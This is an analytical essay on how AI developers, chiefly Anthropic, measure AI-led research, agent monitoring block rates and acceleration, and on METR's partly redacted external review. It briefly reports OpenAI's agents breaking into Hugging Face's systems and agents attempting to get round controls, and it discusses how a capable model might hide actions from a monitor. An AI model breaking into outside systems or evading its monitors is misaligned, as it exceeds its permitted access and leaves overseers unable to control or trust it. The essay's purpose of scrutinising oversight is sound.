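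News reports have already blurred these categories. In the Bloomberg report *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary gives the 26% figure and then adds that Claude "also collaborates with staffers for about 90% of their work". The 90% includes the 26%, but a reader could take them for separate amounts, which would add up to 116%.

Because so much of the work was rated AL3, the 26% headline figure depends heavily on the line between AL3 and AL4. If the rater had moved one in ten AL3 tasks up a level, the figure would have been over 32%. The two levels differ mainly in how closely a person directs the work. A Slack thread may not show that, because an engineer who writes "looks good, carry on" could have read all of the work or none of it.

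Anthropic has good reasons to keep its Slack messages private, but a list of only the ratings and weights, sorted by type of work, would reveal much less and would let an outsider recompute the 26%. To rerun the ratings, the outsider would need the records, the exact version of Claude that did the rating, and the instructions it was given.

### A percentage of what?

To measure AI's share of "work", a company has to choose a unit of work. Suppose that in one month it completes 90 small fixes, which take a person an hour each, and 10 experiments, which take 20 hours each. AI leads 30 of the fixes and none of the experiments. AI led 30% of the tasks, but those tasks account for only about 10% of the hours.

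Counting hours raises a further problem, because AI also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, reports that in April Claude shipped over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. If an index weighted work by the time a person would need to do it, these fixes would count as much as a month's work by 48 people. AI's share of the total would jump, although no one had handed over anything they used to do. If the index used the time people actually spent, the project would barely affect the total.

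The first unit is better for measuring how much AI produces, and the second is better for measuring what people still do. A company could publish the share under both so that readers can see how much it depends on the unit.

Even a perfectly measured share would not give the pace of development. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of a project by a factor of *s* and leaves the rest alone, the whole project speeds up by:

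$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

If work that used to take 26% of a project's time now takes none, the project is only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic describes running into it when human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic develops AI around twice as fast as a year ago. That speedup would need some other contribution, such as faster progress on the work where AI only collaborates.

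### Errors in the records and the ratings

Agents usually log everything they do, while two researchers who settle a question over lunch may leave no record. Suppose people lead 80 tasks and AI leads 20, but the records include all 20 of AI's tasks and only 60 of the people's. The index would then put AI's share at 25% (20 of 80 recorded tasks) instead of 20%.

An error like this distorts the trend little if it stays constant from month to month, but it may well grow. Staff who hand more work to agents have less reason to describe their own work in messages, so the index could rise without any change in who leads the work. Anthropic could test for this by following a few teams closely for a week and comparing what they did with the records.

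Anthropic used Claude to rate Claude's work, and Claude may make errors as a judge. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists judge error among the difficulties that Anthropic acknowledges, along with the lack of a standard method. However, a constant tendency to rate tasks too high can't explain the rise since February, provided that Anthropic used the same model and instructions for both months. If the rater had routinely promoted 5% of lower-level tasks to AL4, February's figure would have been about 5% or more, but it was under 1%.

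The rater could still have made more mistakes in August, when far more tasks may have been close to the boundary between AL3 and AL4. If it rated one in ten true AL3 tasks as AL4 and made no other errors, the true AL4 share would be about 19% rather than 26%. That would still be a large rise from under 1%, so the upward trend is much more certain than the exact share.

People could check Claude's ratings by grading a random sample of the same work without seeing how Claude rated it. If the graders agreed with each other, a sample of 400 tasks would let them estimate the share to within about four percentage points. The sample should include tasks from both months.

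### Choosing what to publish

A company that measures many things can publish only the results that serve its interests, and readers can't be sure which results serve Anthropic's. A high figure for AI-led research may impress investors, and ETV Bharat reports that the company is preparing to go public. A high figure also supports its chief executive's call for the industry to slow down. But a company that wanted to avoid regulation might prefer a low figure.

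Anthropic plans to publish its metrics regularly, according to Mint. Regular publication helps because outsiders would notice if the company left out an unfavorable figure. It would help more if the company set the definitions and publication dates in advance and recalculated old figures whenever it changed the method.

Regular publication also makes the number easier to turn into a target. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. If a regulator limited the share of research that AI may lead, a company could have its staff split each high-level prompt into five smaller ones. The same work would then look like AL3, but the people would have no more control than before. Staff could also make their work look more automated than it is, if managers reward teams for automating.

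*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that other developers could reproduce the method on their own data, with validation by third parties. Reproducing a method in this sense is different from recomputing or rerunning Anthropic's figure. If OpenAI applied the method to its own records and got 35%, this would show that the method works elsewhere, but it would not verify Anthropic's 26%. Only third parties who saw Anthropic's records could do that.

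The two companies would also be hard to compare if each used its own model as the rater. If one reported 26% and the other 35%, the difference might come from the research or from the raters. The companies could reduce this problem by having both models rate the same few hundred invented work records, after a group of people had agreed on the right level for each.

### One blocked decision in 47,000

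Alongside the index, Anthropic published figures on how it monitors its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks each action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. Of the more than one billion agent decisions Anthropic analysed from that month, the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000 (0.002%).

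Even at one block per 47,000 actions, a billion actions produce about 21,000 blocks, or nearly 700 a day. Estimating how many bad actions the agents attempted also requires the share of blocks that were correct and the share of bad actions that the monitor catches, neither of which is included in the block rate.

$$\text{bad actions attempted} = \frac{\text{blocks}\times\text{share of blocks that were correct}}{\text{share of bad actions caught}}$$

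All four rows below fit the same published rate:

| Blocks that were correct | Bad actions caught | Bad actions attempted | Bad actions that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 24,000 | 2,400 |
| 100% | 10% | 213,000 | 191,000 |
| 50% | 90% | 12,000 | 1,200 |
| 50% | 10% | 106,000 | 96,000 |

The number that got through varies by a factor of about 160. Half of the blocks could plausibly have been mistakes. If the monitor wrongly stopped just one harmless decision in 100,000, it would make 10,000 mistaken blocks in a billion decisions.

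A change in the rate would be equally hard to interpret. If it fell by half next year, the agents might be behaving better, the monitor might be missing more misbehavior, or the agents might be taking twice as many trivial steps. The rate also counts an attempt to delete a temporary file the same as an attempt to copy a model's weights out of the company.

Reviewers can estimate what the monitor misses by reading a random sample of the decisions it allowed, but this takes a lot of reading. If they read *n* decisions and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad decisions is below about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one allowed decision in 47,000 was bad, they would have to read about 141,000 without finding a bad one.

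It takes much less work to plant bad actions on purpose and count how many the monitor stops. If it stopped 90 out of 100, its catch rate on actions of that kind would probably be between 83% and 94%. If all 21,000 blocks were correct, the number of attempted bad actions would then be between about 22,500 and 26,000. Planted actions may be easier to spot than real ones, though, especially if a capable model is trying to hide what it does. Even so, readers would learn far more from the block rate and a catch rate from planted tests than from the block rate alone.

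A second monitoring system reviews the agents' work afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000, go to human reviewers. If the reviewers only have time for 50, that number will stay the same even if serious cases become more common.

The published figures also allow a rough consistency check. Business Today reports that the second system flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, or 220 to 440 million in August. Dividing the billion decisions by the August figure gives only two to five per transcript, which is surprisingly few for agents that can work for hours. Perhaps a transcript is a short extract, or the second system covers more agents than the first. Either would be fine, but readers can't tell whether both systems watch the same work. Anthropic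 could settle this by defining "decision" and "transcript".

### How much computing power goes to safety

For the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work. For AI-driven research and development, the share was about 12%. Ghaffary reports this as between 6% and 12% of the company's computing resources going to "safety monitoring". But Anthropic's safety work includes research as well as monitoring, and its total covers only research and development, not the computing power used to serve customers.

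Together, the two percentages imply that AI-driven research can't have used much more than half of the computing power, provided it is part of all research. If it had used 60%, its safety work alone would have taken 12% of that, or 7.2% of the total, which is more than the 6% reported for all research. This assumes that Anthropic defined safety the same way for both figures, and rounding makes the limit slightly imprecise.

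A single week is a small sample. If a team started a large experiment that increased all other computing by half, the safety share would fall from 6% to about 4% without anyone doing less safety work. The share also depends on what the company counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could reasonably classify that work as safety or as product development.

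Anthropic calls its estimates conservative and, according to Business Today, points out that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power. The share of research staff who work on safety would be an obvious figure to report alongside the estimates, although a company would have the same difficulty defining safety work.

### Who wrote the code?

Companies also report how much of their code AI writes. Anthropic puts Claude's share at over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more. Both figures can be right because the leaders included scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covers only lines that Anthropic merged into its production code and could trace to Claude.

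The lines that Anthropic didn't trace to Claude include some that Claude wrote, because the tracing has gaps, and some that ordinary software generated automatically. If 8 of every 100 lines were generated automatically and Claude had written 80, its share would rise to 80 out of 92, or 87%, once the automatic lines were excluded. A rival that reported 75% might therefore rely on AI just as heavily but define the share differently.

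Anthropic also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At that rate, an engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would now merge 800. If Claude wrote 80% of them, the other 160 would exceed the engineer's entire 2024 output, yet Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing code rather than typing it. The number of lines not credited to Claude would have fallen only if Claude's share were above 87.5%. The true share may be that high, or a lot of the remaining code may be automatically generated. The typical engineer may also differ from the average one.

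The baseline for the eightfold increase is not entirely clear. The essay's introduction compares current output with 2021 to 2025, but a later passage compares it with 2024 alone. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and then began to climb, so the average for 2021 to 2025 should be higher than the figure for 2024. The two comparisons should therefore give different multiples, though rounding may explain why both are reported as eightfold.

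Anthropic acknowledges that eight times as much code almost certainly does not mean eight times the productivity. In March 2026 it asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Neither figure can be compared with METR's estimate of a doubling in speed, because the code figure is relative to 2024, the survey figure to a hypothetical present without AI, and METR's to a year earlier.

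### OpenAI's automated intern

OpenAI reported a milestone instead of a percentage. In autumn 2025 it set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that month it announced that it had succeeded "according to our measurements". OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

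A milestone is easier to understand than an index, but it gives outsiders less information. They need to know what success rate it requires, who picked the tasks, and how much help a person may give before a success stops counting. METR's time horizons for the same model can differ tenfold depending on whether the required success rate is 50% or 80%, and a company could reach the milestone months earlier by choosing the lower rate.

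OpenAI's milestone can't be placed confidently on Anthropic's scale. "Under human direction" sounds like AL3, but completing several days of work from a clear brief sounds more like AL4. The two announcements therefore don't show that either company is ahead. OpenAI also set the goal, wrote the definition and judged the result, all with a public deadline approaching. It may have judged fairly, but it had an incentive to be generous to itself.

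OpenAI gives a good reason for publishing. It argues that the public needs to know how AI is driving research inside the companies, in addition to getting reports on risks, incidents and safeguards.

### The case for production data

Production data are records of a system in real use, including use inside the company that built it. Despite the problems above, they can help answer questions that staged tests can't. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks reveal a lot about what models can do, but that finding out how much models speed up AI development requires looking inside a company.

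Anthropic has reported results from two of its own tests. In the first, it asks each model it releases to make a small AI training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The conditions are fixed, so the comparison between models is fair, but Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up of real training. In the second test, AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

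Production data have the opposite weakness. The tasks are real, but they keep changing. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on its most open-ended coding problems in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if a Claude judge finds that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. If staff trust the agent more and check less, they will correct it less, and the success rate will rise even if the work is no better. If they give it harder problems as it improves, the rate will understate the progress.

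A company can combine the two approaches by building a test from real work. Anthropic found 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn during a session with Claude. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

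The test deliberately used sessions in which the researchers had done poorly. Anthropic therefore repeated it on 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models won only about 20% of the time. This is a useful check, since a judge that always preferred Claude would have given similar results in both tests. It also shows how much the win rate depends on which moments are selected. If Mythos Preview won 20% of the second set, its win rate across both sets would be about 42%. The 64% figure is reasonable for tracking improvement between models, but it does not show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

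Anthropic also examined past failures of its claude.ai website and found that an automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them before release. This is more convincing than any staged test could be, because the bugs had got past real engineers. But readers would also need to know how many sound changes Claude would have wrongly flagged to judge whether the review is worth using.

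Safety evaluation inside companies seems to rely on production data as well. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, four of them in industry. The industry participants evaluated their own companies' systems using usage records, user feedback, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, rather than published benchmarks. One described these internal evaluations as constantly adapting, whereas only one of the five regularly updated a published benchmark.

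The interviews help explain why the public tests fall behind. Several participants did not know whether anyone used their benchmarks. One had planned to maintain his but lost the incentive when he heard nothing back. Another thought that companies often publicise safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign. Companies rarely share their internal evaluations or let outsiders examine them. The public tests may therefore have little to do with a company's decisions, while the internal tests that do affect those decisions stay hidden from the public.

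Li and colleagues acknowledge that the five people they interviewed, found mostly through professional contacts and social media, can't represent the industry. The interviews also don't show that the internal evaluations are any good. A company that keeps changing its tests can respond to new dangers, but it can also become unable to tell whether this year's model is safer than last year's. Li and colleagues ask companies to publish at least a general description of their methods. A company could go a little further and keep one part of its evaluation fixed, so that it can compare models over time while changing the rest.

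### What outsiders could estimate for themselves

Some other signs of research automation depend less on a company's goodwill. If AI is replacing researchers, for example, a company should spend a growing share of its research budget on computing rather than salaries. Economists would call this the capital share. A company that spends $8 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on research staff has a capital share of 80%. Outsiders can estimate this roughly from published accounts and job advertisements, and more easily once a company is publicly traded.

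| Measure | What it could show | Who could estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Outsiders, for released models |
| Capital share of research spending | Whether computing is replacing staff | Outsiders, roughly |
| Number of research staff | Whether the company still needs more people | Outsiders, roughly |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work people still do | The company |
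| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Whether people can still check AI's work | The company |
| Attempts by AI to get round controls | Whether the company can still control its agents | Mostly the company |

The measures that outsiders can estimate are the least specific. A capital share that rises from 80% to 90% might mean AI has taken over research jobs, or only that the company is training a bigger model. Headcount can grow even as AI takes over most of the existing work, if the company keeps finding new things for people to do. None of these signs would be convincing alone, but if a company reported rapid automation while its hiring and spending followed their old trends, outsiders would have reason to question the report.

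The last two rows of the table matter most for safety, and outsiders have almost no information about them. They learn that an agent has bypassed its controls if the company chooses to tell them, or if the agent reaches another organization's systems, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

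## Outside reviews of evidence the public cannot see

A company that won't publish its internal records can let an outside reviewer read them and publish a conclusion, but readers can't recompute the result without the records.

The value of a reviewer's conclusion depends partly on the terms of the review. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. The company under review also decides which records to share, and it may keep the right to remove confidential material before publication. For its November 2026 reviews of Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, which readers otherwise couldn't tell, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

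A reader also needs to know roughly how often the reviewer is wrong. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a company's research has or hasn't sped up sharply. A careful reviewer might report a speed-up 80% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there isn't. If this reviewer reports a speed-up, the reader should raise her estimate from 50% to 80%. But if the reviewer would report one 80% of the time in either case, the reader should stay at 50%, however much data the reviewer saw. Published evidence would help her tell which kind of reviewer she has, and without it she has to rely on the reviewer's record.

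### A conclusion without enough support

METR has criticized a company that gave it access. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that covered the danger of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Anthropic rated the risk of a resulting catastrophe as very low. In May, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating.

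Anthropic based part of its case on a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys.

Even a unanimous answer in a small survey leaves room for substantial disagreement among the whole staff. If 15 randomly chosen employees all answer that a model couldn't do their job, up to about 18% of all staff could still disagree, at 95% confidence. A coarse question can also miss a large speedup, since a researcher who works twice as fast with AI can truthfully answer "no" when asked whether AI could replace her. METR found a similar gap in Anthropic's overall argument, which did not account for the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate AI research before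 it could fully automate it.

METR objected to the presentation of the evidence because Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. The survey covered 15 people, so one response was nearly 7% of the total. Readers who saw only a summary would have had little chance of finding the mistake. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the non-public material METR received, which included the survey questions, details of follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report, and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration.

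METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but more evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one of those fields. Outsiders can check some of this reasoning because METR publishes the data behind the model's time horizon.

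In its review, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence was too weak to justify the company's confidence. The second finding is more useful, and someone who heard only that METR agreed would miss it. METR also published two versions of the review, one of the risk report as first received and one that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make. It advised readers to use the first, which shows METR's opinion before Anthropic responded.

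### The November estimate

METR's next review of Anthropic's research was much larger. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use.

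Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes METR's longer list of the data, which includes the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms and the staff Anthropic credits with particular advances. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. The two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR collected data, did analysis and gave feedback. Their expertise probably improved the review, but their involvement meant that METR relied partly on the company's own analysts.

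METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion is the team's judgment of all the evidence, and METR attributes it to most of the staff on the project. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions internal disagreements.

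The main published measurement behind this judgment uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of one of Anthropic's model cards, explains how the company looks for acceleration. It plots models' scores over time, fits a line in two pieces, and compares their slopes:

$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{points gained per year after the break}}{\text{points gained per year before the break}}$$

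With the break in October 2025, METR put this ratio at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that ratio, Anthropic's models improved about as much in the following year as they would have in nearly two years at the old rate.

The ratio depends as much on the earlier slope as on the later one. If the earlier slope were a third steeper than METR estimated, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.4. METR gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the difference may arise because the index understates Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the first explanation is right, part of the apparent acceleration comes from underestimating the earlier slope.

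Across METR's alternative analyses, the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. A ratio of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to explain. A reader who saw only the range of 1.5 to 2.8 would think the result more secure than it is.

The restriction to "well-specified tasks" is also important. According to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, these are tasks that software or a language model can grade, as opposed to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. METR also lists reasons why its estimate might be too low: some growth rates seem to have risen further recently, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects outside the tests.

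### How much of it is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Several other explanations remain, including new ideas and better staff. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

The published evidence for the 80% is much weaker than the evidence for the acceleration. In informal Slack polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gains don't translate directly into faster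 progress for the whole company.

The polls don't contradict METR's estimate. By Amdahl's law, if AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and did not speed up the rest, the work as a whole would be about twice as fast. But nobody has published what share of the work the 12-fold figure applies to, and the overall speedup depends on that share.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised similar doubts about an earlier staff survey, which put the productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about fourfold. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and how long staff spent answering it, and to say so if the company thought the survey meant little. It also asked for senior staff to estimate a precisely defined quantity. Meeting most of these requests would reveal nothing about how Anthropic trains its models.

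### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence before publication. METR's list of what it saw but couldn't describe includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than it was allowed to make. That may be true, but METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to combine it. The redacted evidence may therefore not all point towards faster progress.

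The redactions are a particular problem for METR's forecast because the public can't see the analysis of bottlenecks behind it. METR saw no convincing evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or new algorithmic advances would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months. This finding matters a great deal to anyone deciding how urgently to act, but METR is not confident in it, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

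METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR's assessment therefore provides no outside support for the company's estimate that about 6% of its research computing went to safety work.

### Do Anthropic's own figures disagree?

Anthropic had published several estimates of its own before METR's. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) adds that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment, partly because its most concrete tests no longer captured further improvement.

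METR also read a private version of that report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was an acceleration factor just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

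A figure of 1.97 is below two, but with this much uncertainty the difference is meaningless. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public could not have learned from Anthropic's report how close the private version came to an even call, because the public version indicated fairly clearly that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

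In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. Mowshowitz puts the card's estimate at a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. About six weeks later, METR reported a doubling, which seems to contradict Anthropic's finding.

But the card's finding covers only the acceleration that AI caused, whereas METR's doubling covers acceleration from any cause. A ratio of 1.9 means progress is 90% faster than before. If AI is responsible for 80% of that increase, AI alone made progress 72% faster, or 1.72 times as fast. This is less than a doubling, so METR's central figures are compatible with Anthropic's finding. At the top of METR's confidence interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives about 2.4, which would contradict the finding.

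The choice of baseline could also change whether Anthropic exceeds a twofold threshold. METR compared the recent rate with a period when Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI, while the August risk report compared research with and without AI. If AI had already made research 20% faster during METR's baseline period, the 1.72 would become about 2.06 relative to research without AI.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure of 1.9 appears to measure the same thing, but it was higher because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

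| Estimate | Quantity | Causes included |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August: less than 2 | Pace of research with AI compared with the pace without it | AI only |
| Anthropic, September: no sustained doubling | Acceleration of progress | AI only |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 card: 1.7 | Growth of the index compared with its earlier growth | Any |
| METR: 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Growth of the index since October 2025 compared with its earlier growth | Any |
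| METR: about 2 (1.3 to 3) | Overall judgment of progress on well-specified tasks | Any |
| Staff polls: about 12 | One person's productivity with AI compared with without it | AI only |

People still dispute whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who describes the assessment as her colleagues' work. After reading the assessment alongside Anthropic's safety framework, she thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

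### Testing the estimate with public scores

Outsiders can't recompute the 1.9 ratio because most of the hundreds of benchmarks in Anthropic's index are internal. The index includes Epoch's public data, but too few scores link the two sets for its results to be directly comparable with Epoch's. An outsider could recompute the ratio from a table of model scores and dates, without the test questions, but Anthropic may not want to reveal how good its unreleased models are.

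An outsider can instead look for acceleration in public scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. This makes faster progress in the industry more believable, but it doesn't directly test METR's finding. METR is asking whether Anthropic sped up again after October 2025, and its baseline already includes some of the effect of reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024.

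Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at the public scores of Anthropic's models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. According to The Indian Express, three of them finished training between July and October.

The newest models have the most influence on the estimate of the new rate, and outsiders can't test them. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20. Three months after the change, a new model would be only 2.5 points above the old trend, which could easily be chance, but after a year a new model would be 10 points above it. If Anthropic releases the newest models, anyone will be able to run them on public benchmarks and see whether they lie on the steeper line.

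A test on public benchmarks could still give a different answer because the benchmarks measure different skills. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and long, independent tasks, while progress in mathematics drives more of the recent growth in Epoch's index. If so, both indices could be right, and Anthropic's would probably be more relevant to whether AI can speed up AI research.

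Other outsiders have tried to draw conclusions from the figures Anthropic does publish. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the jump in Anthropic's index between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview into METR's time horizons. It estimated that the time horizon doubled about 2.9 times in two months, from 12 hours to 87. The estimate assumes that index points convert into hours at the same rate for much stronger models. METR's measurements can't confirm this because they are unreliable above 16 hours.

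Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as one written before 2025. Under every economic model he tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other human did. Even if he is right, doubling researchers' output need not double the pace of progress, because new advances may be getting harder to find.

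These attempts are useful as rough checks, and most suggest some acceleration. None can distinguish a factor of 1.5 from a factor of 2, the range that matters for Anthropic's threshold.

### The case for and against redaction

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, accepts that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he defends them by saying that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Faster rivals would worsen the risks that concern METR. He calls this a tradeoff and says the company is still weighing it.

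The argument that disclosure would help rivals is serious, and it applies to more than technical details. Competitors would learn where to look even from a summary showing that one stage of training had become ten times as efficient. But the information that would help rivals most is also what Anthropic profits most from keeping secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have made a particular redaction for safety reasons alone.

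McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish "in the coming weeks" its own analysis of how fast it is progressing, including where it stands against its safety framework. This analysis would be self-reported, and McCandlish already agrees with many of METR's conclusions, so another statement of agreement would add little. The analysis would be much more useful if it defined the twofold threshold exactly, gave the baseline, and explained how Anthropic separates AI's contribution from other factors.

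Cotra (2026) argued for publication in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, six weeks before METR's report. She argues that it is too early to talk about verifying companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove and no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She says outside investigators should instead produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but would not have to rely on their judgment on every difficult scientific question.

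In her view, publication would let companies learn from each other's safety work in enough detail to copy it. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share such details privately, and past attempts have struggled. Publication would also let scientists outside the companies help set safety standards. A catastrophe would harm these scientists like everyone else, but they have less to gain from fast development. Finally, publication would expose weak or overly friendly evaluators, because other experts could see how they reached their conclusions.

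Cotra doesn't expect complete openness. Her example of a good report is METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR explained its method but didn't publish its code or prompts, so outsiders couldn't rerun the analysis exactly. Cotra still thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. METR acknowledges that its November report falls short of this standard, and that the public must rely on its judgment more than METR considers ideal.

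Another group of outside experts could read the full 100 pages under the same confidentiality and make their own estimate. Even if nothing more were published, readers would at least know whether the conclusion depended on METR's judgment. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena Anthropic for the report, a suggestion he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper.

### Access, independence and editorial control

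Companies have promised evaluators much closer access since September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside the leading companies, naming METR as a suitable one, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea. Less than two weeks later, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addressed how to ensure that this access produces useful results. Even if evaluators may see a great deal, the public's only evidence is what they can publish.

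In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. In a later Reuters report carried by CNA, a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open. According to another source, the dispute is hard to settle because the information a company considers its most valuable intellectual property may also be what an evaluator needs to assess the risk.

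On 15 October Anthropic announced its terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models are off limits. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators:

| Tier | Access | Control over publication | Evaluator |
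|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrowly defined investigation | Anthropic must approve publication | SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None announced |
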